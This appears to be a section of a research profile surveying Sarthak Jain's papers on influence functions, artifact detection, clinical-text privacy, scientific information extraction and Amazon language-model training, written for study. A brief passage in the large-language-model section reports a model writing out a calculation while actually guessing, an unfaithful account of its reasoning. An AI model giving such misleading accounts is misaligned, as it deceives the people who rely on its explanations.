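Even with a list of influential training examples, you still have to work out what they have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, with Jain as second of four authors, highlighted the words that made those examples influential. They were looking for artifacts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the real task.

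Some IMDB reviews contain a score such as "8/10", which a model can use instead of the rest of the review. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed the scores to contradict the reviews, 38% of predictions flipped. Ordinary feature importance ranked a number among the top five words for 64% or 78% of test reviews, depending on the kind of gradient, while versions of the combined method did so for 48% to 99%. The combined method also found previously unreported artifacts. In a hate speech dataset, masking "!" flipped 7.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for masking a random word.

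Nine graduate students then tried to find artifacts that the researchers had planted. They identified 3.7% of them from influential examples alone, 31.6% from highlighted words in the test review and 47.0% from the combination. Nine people is a small sample. The approach also needs a set of test examples on which the artifact causes trouble, and finding such a set is often the hard part.

Jain's internship at Adobe led to a version of influence functions for sequence tagging, in which a model labels each word, for instance as part of a person's or a company's name. In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) measured how the labels on one segment of a training text affect the prediction for one segment of a test text. The formula is the same as before, except that each loss covers only the chosen segment, given the other labels in the text. Two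 of the co-authors, Varun Manjunatha and Ani Nenkova, were at Adobe.

The most convincing test used summaries of clinical trials. Crowd workers had sometimes included the dose when they marked a treatment, but the medical experts who labelled the test set never did. When the model wrongly marked a dose, Jain and colleagues checked whether the most influential training examples for and against the correct label revealed this inconsistency. They did in 97.9% of cases with segment influence and in 35.4% with influence for whole texts. A similarity search revealed it in 87.5%, but only when the researchers already suspected the problem and searched for similar words with conflicting labels.

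Simply looking for training texts with a high loss worked slightly better than the new method at finding random labelling errors. Jain and colleagues also checked their estimates against actual retraining only for a small linear model, where the correlation was 0.89. For the transformer, they used only the final layer's parameters and left out H. The results on doses show that this shortcut is useful, but they don't show that its estimates are accurate.

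### How many examples would flip a prediction?

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used the influence of training examples to help people challenge automated decisions. If removing a few examples would reverse a decision, a person who can show that those examples are mislabelled or irrelevant has an argument for overturning it. Jain did this work before he joined Amazon.

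The method estimates how much the predicted probability would change without each training example, sorts the examples by this estimate, and adds up the changes until they would move the probability across the decision threshold. If a model gives a probability of 0.58 and the largest estimated reductions are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, removing those three examples should lower it to 0.49 and flip the prediction. An improved version then updates the model as if those examples were gone and looks for a smaller set among them.

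In one case, the model misjudged a favourable review of a film about sex, drugs and show tunes, apparently because a single negative review in its training data also mentioned sex and drugs.

Most cases are less neat. Yang and colleagues found a set for 78% of film reviews when the model's input was word counts, and retraining confirmed essentially all of the flips. With BERT vectors, they found a set for 79% and confirmed 72%. But the average set for film reviews contained 151 examples with word counts and 303 with BERT vectors, too many for most people to contest one by one. They had introduced the idea with the example of a student disputing an essay grade, but the method found a set for only about 10% of essay-grading cases. They tested only logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well, and noted that several different sets might flip the same prediction.

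### Large language models

Current language models can write out their reasons, so plausible explanations are easy to get. In an interview for O'Reilly, a researcher described a model that wrote out a calculation while its internal activity showed that it was guessing. *ERASER*'s basic test still applies, since you can alter the written reasons and see whether the answer changes. *PINTO* (2022) describes a way to build this test into training so that a model reading the rationale learns to depend on it.

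Recent results suggest that better-looking rationales don't necessarily have more effect on a model's decision. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested four models that write rationales for judgements about persuasive images. Training on example rationales raised the share of rationales grounded in the image from 61.5% to 79.3%, and made rationales and decisions more consistent. But decisions were most sensitive to the rationale in the models without this training.

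Basu (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models and Unlocking New Applications With It*, found that influence functions can be fragile for large deep models, which limits their practical use. Jain and his co-authors mostly worked with linear models or the last layer of a transformer, so their successes are weak evidence that influence estimates would be reliable for a whole language model.

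## What did he do in medical and scientific text, and at Amazon?

Most of Jain's work outside interpretability is about extracting facts from medical and scientific documents. Labelling this text requires experts, whose time is expensive, so in nearly all of these papers he looks for a cheaper source of training data. He does the same for general-purpose language models in his two published papers from Amazon.

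### Comparing clinical trials

*Learning Disentangled Representations of Texts with Application to Biomedical Abstracts* (Jain, Banner and colleagues, 2018) gave each clinical trial's abstract three vectors, for the patients, the treatment and the outcomes. A doctor looking for evidence might want trials with similar patients, whatever treatment they tested. With one ordinary vector per abstract, the doctor can't tell whether two vectors are similar because the trials studied similar patients, tested the same drug or measured the same outcome.

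Their training data came from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its reviewers had already written separate summaries of the patients, treatment and outcomes for about 41,000 trials. To train the patient vectors, Jain and colleagues took the abstract d of one trial, a summary s of the patients in another trial from the same review, and a text o that should be less similar. They then minimised

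loss = max(0, 1 − sim(d, s) + sim(d, o))

where sim is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If sim(d, s) is 0.7 and sim(d, o) is 0.2, the loss is 0.5, and training moves s closer to the abstract and o further away.

Sometimes o described the patients in an unrelated review, and sometimes it described the treatment or outcomes in the same trial as s. Without the second kind of text, the patient vectors could have succeeded just by capturing the topic of the review.

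The vectors worked well for finding related trials. Using all three, the model placed a trial closer to one from the same review than to one from a different review 91% of the time. The figure was 87% for a single vector trained on similar comparisons and 79% for a standard method based on word counts.

To test whether each vector held only the information it should, Jain and colleagues collected 50 abstracts about hip replacement. In some of the trials it was the treatment, and in others the patients had already had one. The treatment vectors grouped the first kind of trial very well, with an AUC of 0.91, and the second no better than chance (0.46). But the outcome vectors scored almost the same, at 0.89 and 0.42. The patient vectors grouped the trials whose patients had already had a hip replacement only slightly better than the others, at 0.68 against 0.62. The separation was therefore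 partial, though it was much cleaner in a test on hotel and restaurant reviews, where each vector scored above 0.9 on its own subject (the type of business or the reviewer's opinion) and about 0.51 on the other.

In the paper, Jain also relied on the kind of evidence he would soon criticize. The model gave each position in the text a learned weight, which Jain and colleagues compared to attention. They presented a heat map of these weights as a sign that the vectors had separated, but warned that the weights don't correspond exactly to single words, since the model computes them after mixing in neighbouring words. A year later, Jain and Wallace suspected the same kind of mixing in the BiLSTM.

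### Patient privacy

Hospitals can't freely share notes that identify patients, but researchers might still want to share a language model trained on them. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), joint first authors Lehman and Jain and their colleagues tested whether such a model would reveal a named patient's illnesses. They took intensive care notes with the real names already removed, inserted made-up names and trained BERT on the altered notes.

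Simple methods mostly failed to recover anything useful. When Lehman and colleagues used the model to rank diagnoses for a named patient, it scored an AUC of 0.61, which is better than chance. But ranking the most common diagnoses first for every patient scored 0.93, so the model was no help in guessing a patient's diagnoses. Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the notes made almost no difference.

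This is only mildly reassuring, because a more advanced method, which had the model generate text, gave inconclusive results. Names were also rare in the original notes, and other hospitals may use them more often. Lehman and colleagues expected larger models to be riskier than BERT, and thought models designed to generate text might be too. They advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

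### Extracting results from whole papers

*SciREX* (Jain, van Zuylen and colleagues, 2020) came out of Jain's internship at the Allen Institute. It represents each main result of a machine learning paper by its dataset, metric, task and method. For example, one result consists of the SQuAD dataset, the "exact match" metric, the machine comprehension task and the BiDAF method.

The problem is fairly easy when one sentence contains all four items, but in a full paper the task might appear in the introduction, the method in a later section, and the dataset and metric in the results. In the papers that Jain and colleagues studied, 99% of the four-part results were spread across more than one sentence, and 55% across more than one section. The average paper had 5,737 words and mentioned datasets, metrics, tasks and methods 360 times, but only eight distinct items belonged to its main results.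 You also can't find pairs of items and join them afterwards, because researchers may use one dataset for several tasks, each with its own metric.

Jain and colleagues started building their dataset with distant supervision, which creates training labels automatically by matching text against an existing database. They used Papers with Code, a public collection of machine learning results. A result listed for a paper should appear somewhere in that paper, but the database doesn't record where, and it may use different names. A model trained on scientific abstracts marked the likely mentions, and a program linked them to the database by the words they shared. An expert then corrected the labels.

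This produced 438 fully labelled papers. About 83% of the labels needed no correction, and the automatic step cut the expert's time from 2.48 to 1.34 seconds per item. The links to the database were less reliable, and 12% of mentions had a wrong one.

Jain and colleagues also built a model to show how hard the task was. It finds the mentions, selects the ones that matter to the results, groups those that refer to the same thing, and identifies which sets of four things make up a result. The table gives the model's F1 when each stage receives correct input, when the model does every step itself, and when it does every step except selecting which items matter.

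| Output | Correct input | Whole system | Told which items matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the main results | 0.987 | 0.307 | 0.668 |
| Pairs of related items | 0.570 | 0.096 | 0.334 |
| Complete four-part results | 0.611 | 0.008 | 0.268 |

The whole system almost never got a complete result right, because mistakes at each stage carried over into the next. Judging which items mattered caused the most trouble. The model relied too much on how often a paper mentioned something. The important items it recognised averaged 15 mentions, compared with six for those it got wrong. In one paper, it missed "the parameter counts", which appeared only twice but were among the things the researchers reported.

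So *SciREX* was useful as a dataset and a demonstration of the problem, but not as a working extractor. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) reached a similar conclusion, finding that the model usually returned too many groups of items, so it missed fewer correct groups but included many wrong ones.

Jain probably worked on SUPP.AI, the dietary supplement tool, during the same internship. He is the fourth of eight authors on *SUPP.AI* (Wang, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020). The team had too few labelled examples of supplement interactions, so they trained their model on labelled drug interactions, a closely related problem.

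### Connecting facts across paragraphs

During his internship at Microsoft, Jain worked on a version of the problem in which the system is given a drug, a gene, a mutation and a full article, and determines whether the article reports that the mutation affects the response to the drug. Cancer specialists need this information to choose treatments, but it is scattered across millions of papers.

Distant supervision, which uses a database to label text automatically, works badly on whole articles. A database may link a drug to a mutation, but a long article can mention both for unrelated reasons, so many of the labels will be wrong. *Modular Self-Supervision for Document-Level Relation Extraction* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2021), on which Jain was fourth of six authors, divides the problem into two parts. One classifier identifies a paragraph that states a relation, and another identifies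 which expressions in the article are interchangeable.

In one article, the drug cobimetinib and the mutation K57T never appear in the same paragraph, but you can connect them in three steps:

1. One paragraph calls cobimetinib a MEK inhibitor.
2. Another treats K57T as one of the mutations of the gene MAP2K1.
3. A third reports that cells with MAP2K1 mutations remained sensitive to MEK inhibitors.

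It follows that K57T is sensitive to cobimetinib.

Zhang and colleagues trained the paragraph classifier by distant supervision from three databases of known relations. Labelling paragraphs this way is safer than labelling whole articles, since a drug and a mutation in the same paragraph are more likely to be mentioned for the same reason. For the other classifier, they started with identical names and phrases such as "the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib", then found more examples using the rule that if A can stand in for B, and B for C, then A can stand in for C.

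They tested the system on 430 articles that experts had already read and recorded. The table gives F1 for all relations and for the 17% in which key items, such as the drug and the mutation, never appear together in the same paragraph.

| System | All relations | Never in one paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.194 | 0.053 |
| Multiscale (2019) | 0.312 | 0.085 |
| GAIN (2020) | 0.373 | 0.100 |
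| Zhang and colleagues | 0.588 | 0.303 |

These are large improvements, though the comparison may be a little unfair to GAIN. It had done well on Wikipedia introductions about eight sentences long, but the articles were too long for it to process whole, so Zhang and colleagues had to give it one paragraph at a time.

The linking step accounts for much of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a standard system for finding expressions that refer to the same thing, F1 on the hard cases fell from 0.303 to 0.029. The standard system almost never made the looser connections that the task requires, such as the one between K57T and "MAP2K1 mutations".

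Even so, only 23% of the relations the full system reported in the hard cases were correct, so a person would have to check them all. The system makes this easier by showing the relevant paragraph and the chain of links, much like the supporting passage that Jain later said curators need. Zhang and colleagues hoped this would speed up curators' work, but they didn't test it.

### Amazon

Jain's work on Titan is unpublished and known only from one line in his CV. His role can't be inferred from his published papers, because their main experiments used other developers' models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B.

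The constraints paper was published as *Aligning to Constraints for Data-Efficient Language Model Customization* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025). Its first author, Fei Wang, did the work as an intern at AWS and is probably the intern whom Jain supervised. "Aligning" here means getting a model to follow a user's requirements, not ensuring that advanced AI systems have safe goals.

Companies usually adapt a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on answers that people have written or labelled. Wang and colleagues tried to do without most of these labels. Their method samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with an automatic check, and trains the model to prefer the answers with higher scores. They distinguished three classes of constraint by what the check has to examine:

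- The answer alone. For example, every label must come from a fixed list.
- The prompt and the answer together. A summary must be relevant to the article it summarises.
- Several prompts and their answers. The same event can't be in the answers to both "What happened before the election?" and "What happened after it?"

Suppose that the model has to label a painter mentioned in a sentence. One sampled answer is "artist" and another is "person, artist". Every artist is a person, so the rules require the label "person" as well, and only the second answer passes. Part of the training loss is

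max(0, P(worse answer) − P(better answer))

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. If this is 0.3 for "artist" and 0.1 for "person, artist", the loss is 0.2, and training shifts probability towards the valid answer. The rest of the loss directly rewards the model for producing the answer with the highest score.

Nobody has to label the painter, but the check doesn't show whether an answer is true. "Person, athlete" would also pass. The method can therefore work well only if the rules exclude many of the model's mistakes.

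For this kind of labelling, training on 1,000 unlabelled examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the same examples with human labels. Wang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 news articles. Consistency is the share of summaries that agree with the article, and the other ratings are out of 5.

| Summaries from | Consistency | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
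| Original model | 0.54 | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| Constraints, no human labels | 0.68 | 3.12 | 3.35 |
| Constraints, 10% human labels | 0.65 | 3.20 | 3.44 |
| Fine-tuning, all human labels | 0.68 | 3.24 | 3.40 |
| People | 0.81 | 3.66 | 3.81 |

The differences between the three trained models are too small to mean much with 100 articles, but all three clearly beat the original.

The method was less successful on questions about the order of events. The original model was so bad at these that Wang and colleagues first had to fine-tune it on 1,000 labelled examples. Constraint training then raised F1 by 2.4 or 5.5 points, depending on how they averaged it, but another 1,000 human labels helped more. This isn't surprising, since the rule that two answers mustn't overlap gives little information about what either should be.

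### Learning from similar questions

*Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* lists a Sarthak Jain second among its seven authors, all affiliated with Amazon during the project, which makes it even more likely that the paper is his. It deals with an inconsistency in language models, which may solve a problem about familiar things but fail on the same problem about unfamiliar ones. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered that Gandhi was absent from the official celebration of Indian independence in 1947, but wrongly placed Bruce Lee at a campus event in 1964. Both questions require the same steps: finding when and where the event happened, finding where the person was at the time, and comparing the two places.

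The researchers had a model generate its own training data. For each question, it wrote 20 similar ones and answered each of them ten times. They kept the questions on which at least nine answers agreed, assuming these answers were probably right. The model then wrote short programs to solve these easier questions, and the researchers trained it on the programs that gave the expected answers. For arithmetic problems, it instead solved one step at a time and added each result to the known facts, until it could write programs that consistently reached the same answer.

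They tested this on Mistral-7B, which had first learned to write such programs from a small starter set. The extra training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 45.0% to 50.8%. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.7%, and to 62.9% when the model could also look up background facts. These results are modest, since each test had about 500 questions and they used only one small model.

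The researchers also tested whether the programs did any reasoning. The programs could query a language model for facts, so one could pass on the original question and return the reply. When the researchers excluded programs that did this, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 56.1% to 45.8% for the model trained only on the starter set, but only from 59.7% to 56.4% for the model with the extra training. The extra training therefore made the programs a more faithful account of how the system reached its answers, although the language model's replies within them remained unexplained.
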